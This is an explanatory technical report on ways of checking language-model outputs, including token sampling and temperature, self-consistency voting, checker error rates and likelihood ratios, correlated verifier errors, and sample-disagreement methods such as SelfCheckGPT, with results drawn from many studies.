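# Self-consistency, re-summarisation and other checks on language model outputs

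## What it takes to check a language model's output

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text that a user gives it. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents, write software and prove theorems. Some of the outputs are wrong, and a wrong output usually reads as fluently as a right one. Checking an output means estimating whether it is right when nobody has the correct answer at hand. The methods range from asking the model the same question again to running the program it has written, and they differ a good deal in how much time and computation they take and how much reliability they add. For every method, it matters whether the check fails on the same cases as the model.

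The *generator* is the model that produces the output. The *checker* is whatever accepts, rejects or scores that output. It may be another model, the same model with a different prompt, an ordinary program, a comparison with a document, or a vote.

### How a model draws an answer

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the usual way of picking the next token to throwing a dart at random at a line of length 1. The line is divided into one piece per candidate token, each as long as that token's probability, and the piece the dart hits gives the next token. The model adds that token to the text, recomputes the probabilities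 and draws again, until it draws a marker that ends the text. One complete output drawn this way is called a *sample*. Two samples for the same prompt can differ at an early word and end in different answers, because each word changes the probabilities of the words after it.

A setting called temperature, written T, stretches or shrinks the pieces before the throw. If token v has score z(v), its probability is

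exp(z(v)/T) divided by the sum of exp(z(u)/T) over all tokens u.

At temperature T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top token, and the procedure becomes *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that temperature "does not change what the model knows". Drawing a hundred samples therefore shows how the model spreads its probability over possible answers, but gives it no new information. Aboulalaâ notes that a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct.

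For models that reason at length, providers usually recommend a temperature between 0.6 and 1, because low temperatures can trap a model in repetitive loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Some commercial models no longer let users choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message according to which only the default value of 1 is allowed. Anyone who builds a check from repeated samples of such a model's output cannot use temperature to control how much the samples vary.

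Most current models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. This *chain of reasoning*, often called a chain of thought, is itself sampled text, and it makes a large difference to accuracy. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave three small models original and altered school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection. The most common of four answers was right 12.1% of the time when the prompt forbade reasoning, while a single answer with reasoning was right 85.1% of the time.

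The chain also gives a checker more to examine than a bare answer, but it is not a transcript of the computation that produced the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model reached the same answer in all three samples on 93% of a set of logic puzzles, and cites this as evidence that the model's answer was fixed before it finished writing. The model also got about 97% of the puzzles right, so easy puzzles would explain the 93% figure equally well. An outside checker may not see the chain at all. Claude Haiku 5.5 omits the text of its thinking by default, and Anthropic offers a summary on request.

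### Three uses of a check

A checker can choose among several outputs, withhold a doubtful one, or provide a training signal for a model. How much harm a checker's mistake does depends on the use.

Choosing a correct output from several samples requires that at least one sample is correct and that the checker picks it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as the product of these two probabilities and shows that they can differ widely. With enough samples, the older model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, but its most frequent answer was correct on only about 43%. Extra samples also help less than the model's average success rate suggests. The model solved an average problem 27% of the time, so ten tries would give a 96% chance of at least one success if all problems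 were equally hard. The actual rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Withholding starts with a single output, which the checker either releases or sends to a person. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), which concerns a medical system of this kind, tracks both the share of cases released and the accuracy among them. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and a checker releases 60, of which 57 are right. Accuracy among released answers is 95%, but a person now has to read the other 40, 13 of which were right. Both numbers are needed because a checker can often raise accuracy by releasing fewer answers.

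When a checker is used in training, it gives each of many sampled responses a reward of 1 or 0, and the training procedure makes rewarded responses more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in such rewards and found that the structure of the errors mattered more than their frequency. One model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, although another model collapsed at 30%. Errors that a model can learn to provoke are far worse, because a false accept that spoils one answer in ordinary use can, in training, lead the model to produce similar answers repeatedly. When a checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

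### Measuring a checker

A *false accept* is a wrong output that the checker passes, and a *false reject* is a correct output that it rejects. The false-accept rate is a fraction of the wrong outputs, and the false-reject rate is a fraction of the correct ones. If 40 of 100 outputs are wrong and the checker passes 4 of them, the false-accept rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. If it rejects 15 of the 60 correct outputs, the false-reject rate is 25%.

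False rejects do damage when the system replaces answers that its checker rejects. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) had a small model re-examine all its answers to 1,221 common-sense questions. Accuracy fell by 4.17 points, with harmful changes of answer on 5.94% of the questions.

Plain accuracy does not show this, because a checker that accepts everything scores 90% when 90 of 100 answers are right. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of right outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs refused. (Each share is the "recall" for its class, so the measure is also called macro recall.) The checker that accepts everything gets 100% and 0%, which average to 50%, the same as deciding by coin flip. The checker in the previous example, with its 75% and 90%, scores 82.5%.

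Many checkers judge invalid outputs more accurately than valid ones, or the reverse. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, to write programs that judge whether an AI agent has completed its task. Depending on the model, the programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones.

Many checkers return a score instead of a verdict, and the user decides how high a score must be to pass. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such a checker ranks right outputs above wrong ones, without fixing that threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.5, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, only one of the four right–wrong pairs (0.5 against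 0.7) is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect checker has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

The figure depends on which pairs of answers are included. For a checker of software repairs, Iyengar found 0.79 when pairs could come from different tasks and 0.75 when both answers addressed the same task. Part of the higher figure came from recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help in choosing between two repairs for the same fault.

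### The same checker on good and bad generators

A user who knows both error rates still can't tell how far to trust an accepted answer. Suppose a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and it checks 1,000 answers from each of two generators.

| | Generator right 80% of the time | Generator right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 200 |
| Right answers accepted | 720 | 180 |
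| Wrong answers | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 80 |
| All accepted | 740 | 260 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 97.3% | 69.2% |

Both columns use the same checker, but it receives a different proportion of wrong answers in each. In general, if the generator is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the share of accepted answers that are right is tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

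The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. An accepting verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is right by t/f, the *likelihood ratio*, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9 here. Odds of 4 to 1 become 36 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4. If the generator is right 20% of the time on some question and a user keeps sampling until the checker accepts an answer, that answer is still right only 69.2% of the time. Iyengar derives this ceiling for any number of samples. Accepted answers are therefore least reliable on hard questions, where the user has the greatest need for a checker.

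### Why the errors have to differ

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. That is what a checker supplies if it finds the generator's wrong answers as convincing as the right ones, however well it does on other people's mistakes. (Different errors are not sufficient, of course. A coin shares no blind spots with anyone and also has a ratio of 1.)

Agrawal and colleagues measured the ratio directly by changing only the checker and keeping the candidate answers, prompt and decision rule fixed. When the small models judged their own solutions, the ratio for a favourable verdict was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, a harder set. With gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, the ratios were 47.5 and 11.8. Compared with a plain majority vote, self-checking lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH-500, while checking with the larger model raised it by 5.0 and 5.9. In one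 transcript, a small model copied out the condition that a girl earns $4 per mowing only after the first four times, then repeated the solution's misreading and approved paying her for every mowing. The larger checker also came from a different family and had training in reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from its strength and how much from its independence.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same tendency in models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a model misjudged its answer were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

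Repeating a check has the same limit. Suppose the checker from the table runs twice on each answer from the generator that is right 80% of the time, and only answers accepted both times are kept. If the two runs err independently, 648 right answers and 2 wrong ones remain, so 99.7% of the accepted answers are right. If the second run repeats every error of the first, the figure stays at 97.3%. Lu (2026) argues formally in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that majority votes over repeated checks of one output improve reliability when the checks are independent, and that correlated calls to a language model do not meet that condition.

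In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works out a case where the checks' verdicts are partly correlated. Half the answers are right, each check passes 30% of wrong answers, and the verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five acceptances, the probability that an answer is right is 95.3%, whereas the formula for independent checks gives 99.8%. Repeating the checks cannot remove any errors that pass every time. How strongly real models' errors coincide is an empirical question that arises when several models or checks are used together.

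### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, cite factorisation as a standard case of this asymmetry. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes it from a factual version, in which recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a checker built from a language model's own probabilities can score right answers above wrong ones even when the model is unable to generate the right ones.

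Whether an output is easier to check than to produce depends on the task, and *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) states that "verification is not universally easier than generation". Multiplying the factors checks a factorisation completely. A long proof, however, may fail because its author overlooked one case, and a reader who overlooks the same case will find no error in what is written.

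Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both generators and checkers and found that errors by strong generators were harder to detect than errors by weak ones. Checkers also rejected more correct answers as problems grew harder. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same effect of generator strength in difficult open-ended mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on its own solutions. Newer models have overtaken all three, but the finding concerns the gap between generator and checker, which a better generator can widen.

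### The families of checks

The simplest checks use only the model that produced the output. *Self-consistency* samples several answers and returns the most frequent one. Disagreement among the samples can also serve as a warning, even without choosing an answer.

Summaries, programs and formal statements seldom have one short answer to count, so other checks produce the work again in a different form and look for differences. In this report, "re-summarisation" refers to a group of related procedures rather than one standard method. Each writes a fresh summary of the same material and compares it with the first. In a *blind description*, a model states what a program or formal statement does without seeing the original request, so that someone can compare the description with what the user asked for. A *round trip* translates an output back into the form of its input to check whether the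 meaning stayed the same.

Trained scorers learn from examples of good and bad work. An *outcome reward model* scores a whole solution or its final answer, and a *process reward model* scores each step. A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes out its reasoning about an output before judging it.

*External checkers* rely on something other than a language model's judgement, such as a test suite that runs the program, a proof checker that confirms each inference, or a document that supports or contradicts a claim. Systems can also combine several models or several of these checks.

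Rule-based and model-based checkers tend to err in different directions. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, a rule that matched final answers against a key rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

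## Voting over repeated answers

Self-consistency requires only the generator and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it for questions with one short answer, such as a number or the letter of an option. It has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers and to finish in a fixed form, such as "The answer is 18".
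2. Draw N samples from this prompt at a temperature above zero, each independently of the others.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample and normalise it, so that "18", "$18" and "18.00" count as the same answer.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

If five samples end in 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, the procedure returns 18. The answer with the most votes wins, even without a majority. The procedure counts only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. Wang and colleagues expected right answers to win because different lines of sound reasoning lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

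The gains were large for the time. PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 56.5% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. A version of GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, so voting helped most where the model already solved a fair share of the problems. Voting required generating 40 solutions per question instead of one.

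The method used to extract answers from outputs can decide the result of a vote. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, recomputed votes from stored outputs of a small mathematics model on MATH-500. The vote was right 54.9% of the time when they extracted answers with software that parses mathematical expressions. When they used a simpler rule that kept only the last boxed expression, 36.5% of the outputs had no usable answer and accuracy fell to 37.4%. Outputs without an answer should count as abstentions. On an older collection in which 22.6% of outputs were invalid, treating them all as one shared wrong answer changed the measured accuracy by up to 49 points, because they then counted as many votes for the same answer.

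### The answer that more votes favour

The effect of voting is easiest to see on a question with two possible answers. Suppose each sample is right with probability 60%, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is right when at least three are right. Exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, exactly four 25.9% and all five 7.8%, so the vote is right 68.3% of the time.

| Chance that one sample is right | Vote over 5 is right | Vote over 25 is right |
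|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |

If the model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer, the wrong answer has a 60% chance, and voting strengthens it in the same way. As the number of answers, N, grows, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, whether right or wrong. Li and Long (2026) call voting a "mode amplifier" in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, where the mode is the most probable answer.

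When there are more than two possible answers, the right answer can be likely to win the vote even if each vote has only a 40% chance of being right. Gui and colleagues take a pool of 20 stored answers, eight of them right, and draw nine at random as votes. The right answer wins only 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are identical, but 97.8% of the time if they are all different, because two right votes are then enough to beat any wrong answer. Differences among wrong answers also help in practice. Across 104 combinations of reasoning model and test set, the right answer won the vote more often than it won a majority, by a median of 5.8 percentage points.

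In the long run, voting helps when the *vote margin* is positive and does harm when it is negative. The margin is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. In Gui and colleagues' pool, it is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 if the wrong answers agree and 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 if they all differ.

Li and Long also state how quickly this happens. Let p be the probability of the correct answer, q that of the most likely wrong one, and m the number of possible answers. If p is greater than q, the probability that a vote over N samples goes wrong is at most

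(m − 1) · exp(−sN), where s = −ln(1 − (√p − √q)²).

The bound shrinks by a constant factor with each extra vote. For p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, s is about 0.02, and the bound halves with every 34 votes. The bound is loose, allowing an error of 60% for 25 votes when the true figure is 15.4%, but it does describe how the error falls. It also shows that the speed depends on more than the margin. A margin of 0.1 gives an s more than three times as large when the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1 as when they are 0.55 and 0.45, because fewer votes go to the two leading answers and random variation affects the difference between their vote counts less.

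If a wrong answer is the most likely one, the same kind of bound applies in reverse, and the chance that the right answer wins shrinks exponentially. Li and Long drew nine samples per MATH-500 problem from two models, gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A wrong answer beat the right one on 28.4% and 27.2% of the problems. On 6.6% of all problems, for both models, the right answer appeared at least once and lost. (They cut every solution off at 1,024 tokens, which may account for some of the failures.)

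### Votes compared with a perfect checker

Instead of counting answers, *best-of-N* draws N samples and returns the one a checker scores highest. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, compare how many samples each method needs when the vote margin, Δ, is positive. Voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples. If the checker always scores the correct answer highest, best-of-N needs on the order of 1/Δ.

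Voting needs more samples than a perfect checker because the correct answer has to get more votes than any other answer, while a checker needs it to appear only once. After N votes, the correct answer leads its closest rival by NΔ votes on average, but chance shifts that lead by an amount on the order of √N. The average lead exceeds this variation only once N is larger than about 1/Δ². With a perfect checker, each sample is correct with probability at least Δ, so the probability that all N samples are wrong is at most (1 − Δ)^N, which is small once N is a few times 1/Δ. For a margin Δ of 0.1, 1/Δ² is 100 and 1/Δ is 10. For a margin of 0.01, they are 10,000 and 100.

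When there are two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote needs about 65 samples to be right 95% of the time, while a perfect checker needs four. At 40%, a perfect checker needs six samples, but voting can't reach 95% with any number of samples because the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Real checkers do worse than perfect ones because they accept some wrong answers, which limits their accuracy however many samples are drawn. Voting is limited by the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right.

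### Worse on most questions, better on average

Voting can lower accuracy on most of the questions in a test while raising the average. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning, and drew 64 samples per question from each. For each question, the paper compares the chance that a single sample is right with the chance that a vote over 64 is right.

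Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions and registered it before analysing the other 151. Among those 151, voting lowered the chance on 60.3% of questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them, the model is right 20% of the time and its most common answer is wrong, so voting lowers the chance of a correct answer to 5%. On the other four, the model is right 50% of the time and its most common answer is correct, so voting raises the chance to 80%. The average rises from 32% to 35% because the four gains of 30 points outweigh the six losses of 15. Where the most common answer is wrong,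 accuracy is often low before voting, so it can't fall far. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses on a single question were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

The 56.6% and 65.7% sound worse than they are, because a fall from 3% to zero counts as a harmed question just as a fall of 47 points does. Llama also scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Someone who only wants the highest total score would still choose to vote. But on a particular hard question, voting over many samples can reduce a fair chance of the right answer to almost none.

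One remedy is to vote only on questions where voting helps. Using the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question would give an accuracy of 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are several points too high because the same samples are used both to choose the number and to score it. Bahuguna tested two rules, or gates, for making this choice without the key.

The agreement gate draws eight samples and returns their most frequent answer if at least three-quarters of them agree. Otherwise it collects 64 votes. It scored 36.8% and 31.2%, practically the same as always taking 64 votes. High agreement was a poor sign of correctness. On questions where at least three-quarters of all samples agreed, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama, slightly less than on the questions where Llama's samples agreed least. Bahuguna cannot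 explain this and leaves it as an open problem. However, the gate's design explains part of its failure. Both branches return a most frequent answer, and if six of eight samples agree, 64 votes will usually favour the same answer, so the gate can seldom change the outcome or prevent a harmful vote.

The entropy gate instead skips the large vote when the average entropy of four samples is low. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The gate did not improve on 64 votes by more than a tenth of a point for either model. The reason is that it was measuring how predictable the prose was. Qwen's solutions average about 602 tokens, only one of which is the answer, and in a sample of these solutions, average entropy was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it.

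### Thin victories in small models

Voting causes a different kind of harm when the votes are few and scattered. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, each at normal precision and in a compressed 4-bit version. They compared greedy decoding with a vote over five samples on 200 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500.

Depending on the model and test, voting corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of questions and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. The net effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. On GSM8K, voting raised the uncompressed 0.5-billion model's score by only 1.5 points but changed more than a fifth of its answers: 12% from wrong to right and 10.5% from right to wrong.

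For 80% to 90% of the spoiled answers, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In 42% to 67% of these cases, the right answer was among the samples. Yang and colleagues conclude that drawing more samples isn't the obvious cure. More samples would help if the model gives the right answer a slightly higher probability than its rivals, but would make it more likely to lose if that probability is slightly lower. Five votes are too few to show which is true. The study used one set of random draws per model and test, so its smaller differences could also be due to chance.

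### Stopping early

Many votes are settled long before the last sample, so a system can stop early. The usual rule is to draw samples one at a time until one answer is far enough ahead. Li and Long tested a rule that stops at a lead of three votes or after nine samples. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, it matched the accuracy of 17 votes using 21% of the tokens. Loo (2025) reports in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that Adaptive-Consistency, a similar method from 2023, used up to 7.9 times fewer samples with a loss of accuracy of less than 0.1%. Bahuguna's agreement gate also has some value as a way to save samples, since it reached the accuracy of 64 votes with 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama.

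These rules save computation but do not correct errors. When a model repeats the same wrong answer, that answer takes a decisive lead immediately, so the rules stop sampling soonest on the errors the model makes most consistently.

Yang and colleagues use a single greedy answer to decide whether to hold a vote at all. The simplest version of this gate uses the average gap between the two most probable tokens at each step of that answer, and other versions add features of the question. The gates skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and cut computation by 36% to 79%. They kept a little over 98% of voting's accuracy, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true share could be as low as 76% for one of the models.

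A fixed budget of votes can also be divided unevenly among questions. Extra votes help most when the right answer is slightly ahead; they add little when it is far ahead and don't help when it is behind. Li and Long derive the best division of votes for known margins, then approximate it by drawing three samples per question and using those to estimate how to divide the remaining votes. On 659 GSM8K problems, with an average budget of nine votes, this made 42 errors, compared with 44 for nine votes on every problem, and used 6% fewer tokens. With an average budget of five, it did worse than equal shares (8.0% errors instead of 7.0%) because the first three samples used up most of the budget. Without an answer key, the method can estimate which answer leads and by how much, but not whether that answer is right.

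### Weighting and filtering votes

Some samples may be more trustworthy than others, so Wang and colleagues tried weighting each answer by the probability that the model assigned to the whole solution. With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, this scored 59.9%, compared with 74.4% for a plain count. The probability of a long text is a product of many numbers below one, so raw probabilities heavily favour short solutions. After a correction for length, the weighted vote scored 74.1%. The corrected probabilities of different solutions were so similar that the weights hardly mattered.

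A much larger test had the same result. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared seven weighting methods with a plain vote over eight samples, using eight models and five sets of questions, for 280 combinations in total. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, the length of the reasoning and the model's own assessment of its answer. No combination beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five looked significant, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes returned the same answer 98.5% of the time. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases, but the advantage was too small, and the questions too few, to produce a detectable difference in the overall results.

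Bahuguna's measurements suggest why the model's confidence in its answer letter is such a weak guide. When a sample from Qwen disagreed with the most frequent answer, the model still typically chose its letter with odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option. The preceding reasoning has apparently determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter, so dissenting samples show as much certainty as the rest. Across the whole test, correct samples showed very high confidence somewhat more often than incorrect ones (82.0% against 76.2%), but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question. Confidence partly reflects how easy a question is, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

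In Althoubi's study, a high probability at the answer token was a sign of a correct answer from Qwen3-8B when the model's long reasoning was switched off, but of a wrong one when it was switched on. A weighting rule tuned in one mode could therefore reduce accuracy in the other.

Not all the evidence is against weighting. Bahuguna notes that Taubenfeld and colleagues, who proposed Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency in 2025, found that every signal they tested carried some information within a question. Bahuguna also describes how Iwase and colleagues (2026) cut chains of reasoning short and let the model complete them again. Correct chains led back to their own answer more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test, although how well this separated correct chains from wrong ones ranged from barely above chance to moderate (AUROC 0.54 to 0.80).

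Such a signal could also be used to drop doubtful chains before the count. Filtering can change a result more than mild weights do, since it removes votes altogether. Althoubi's 280 comparisons cover only weights, so whether filtering works better remains open. Like weighting, any filter based on confidence requires the wrong samples within a question to look less certain than the right ones. The scores of a process reward model can also serve as weights.

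### What voting adds to models trained to reason

Most results from 2022 concern models that wrote a few sentences of reasoning. Current models often write thousands of tokens, revise their reasoning along the way and are right far more often on the first attempt, so there are fewer errors for voting to correct.

Althoubi isolated the effect of long reasoning by running the same Qwen3 models with and without it. With reasoning on, wrong answers to the same question matched more often in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model were identical rose from 38% to 51%. That should make voting less effective, because wrong answers are more likely to outvote the right one when they match.

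But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, it fell only from 47.0% to 33.9%, so a wrong answer could still win the vote on many hard questions.

Across all eight models, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points on MATH-500 for models with reasoning and 3.5 points for those without. The reasoning models had much less to gain because they started from about 95% or 96%. Compared with single answers, voting reduced errors by about a quarter in both groups. Outside MATH-500, it reduced errors by 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

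*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) examines voting on a different sort of test, the American law school admission test, with five samples per question. The strongest models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of 1,037 questions, and they usually repeated their wrong answers all five times too. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and spoiled none, a gain of 1.7 points. Small models were unanimous on only 35% to 45% of questions and gained 3.9 to 4.9 points. For one of them, voting corrected 98 answers and spoiled 58, the same kind of mixed effect that Yang and colleagues observed.

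The gains were similar in size in Loo's small study of Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost, and most of the improvement came with the first three. The lighter Flash-Lite model gained 0.4 points with 20 samples on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. On MATH-500, Flash-Lite's accuracy peaked at around ten samples and then fell slightly. Loo attributes the decline to stray errors in the extra samples. However, the study used another language model to pick the most consistent answer, so that model's mistakes could also be responsible, and accuracy might not have declined if the answers had simply been counted.

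These tests leave little room for improvement. On harder tests, the first few votes can help more, but the gains still flatten quickly. Gui and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and three settings of gpt-oss-20b on 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions. Accuracy with nine votes was only 39% to 66%, yet going from nine votes to 17 added just 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points.

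In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 answers per problem from each of three open reasoning models on 150 problems from recent mathematics contests. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. The right answer was among the 16 in 87.7% of cases, so a perfect choice from the same samples would have gained another nine percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so a better way of counting could not have corrected the other 57% of errors.

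Ma and Zhang then drew eight more answers from the same model and replaced the original winner if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Requiring seven of the eight to agree changed no answers, and requiring five or six changed very few. When the original vote was wrong, the new answers mostly disagreed with one another. The errors were scattered and the right answer was too rare to win, unlike in the law school test, where a wrong answer often won every vote. More samples of the same kind did little in either case.

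Asking the model to write programs that compute the answer did better. When at least six of eight programs agreed on a different answer, switching to it corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. The same model wrote the programs, and Ma and Zhang did not establish whether the improvement came from running them or from working in another form.

### Errors that win the vote

Voting removes errors that vary from sample to sample, such as a multiplication mistake or a dropped minus sign, but not errors that most samples share.

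Drawing more samples repeats any misconception the model learned from its training data, because every sample comes from the same model. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that found this in two strong models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by rewording finance questions in several ways without changing their meaning. For 60% of the questions the models got wrong, they gave the same answer to at least 80% of the versions, and in most of those cases they gave the same wrong answer to every version. A preference for options in certain positions can also look like knowledge. Althoubi describes a test by Ding (2026) in which shuffling multiple-choice options lowered the majority answer's accuracy from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement had depended on the order of the options.

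Voting has trouble correcting a misread question because the work that follows may be sound. In the lawn-mowing problem described earlier, a small model counted too many mowings when calculating the girl's pay. If most samples contain that mistake but multiply correctly, they all reach the same wrong number. Samples with the right reading but later errors reach different totals, which splits their votes.

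Voting also cannot detect when a right answer rests on bad reasoning, because it discards the reasoning before counting the answers. Such answers are surprisingly common on multiple-choice questions. In Althoubi's study, Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA Diamond correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed evenly among the four options on the rest, about 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A lucky guess does no harm on that question if the user needs only the letter, but the vote is no assurance that the explanation is sound or that the same method will work on the next problem.

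Finally, many tasks have no short answer to count. Two correct programs may differ on every line, and two accurate summaries of the same report may not share a sentence, so counting identical outputs would give each one vote. Wang and colleagues limited their method to answers from a fixed set, but suggested that it could extend to free text if there were a good way to measure whether two texts agree.

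## Disagreement between samples as a sign of error

A system can also use repeated samples to detect possible errors. It already has an answer, and it draws more samples only to decide whether to release it. If the samples contradict one another, at least one is wrong. This works for long texts as well as short answers, provided there is some way to judge whether two texts agree.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why disagreement should reveal errors. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability because its training text mentions him often. After "John Smith is a", many professions have similar probabilities, so each sample may name a different one. Invented details should therefore vary between samples, while learned facts should stay the same. The argument covers mistakes caused by missing knowledge, but not misconceptions the model has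 learned.

### Comparing a passage with fresh versions

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for models that return text without token probabilities. The method draws 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1, then scores each sentence of the original passage against them, usually from 0 (supported) to 1 (probably invented).

In 2023, Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing the original passage with 20 fresh ones. In one, a language model is asked whether a fresh passage supports a given sentence from the original. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over all 20 passages. If 14 passages support a sentence, five do not and one reply is unclear, the score is 5.5/20, or 0.275. The other four versions use measures of similarity, multiple-choice questions about the passage, word frequencies, and a classifier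 that recognises contradictions. The yes-or-no version needs a capable model, because the weaker models they tried could not make the comparison.

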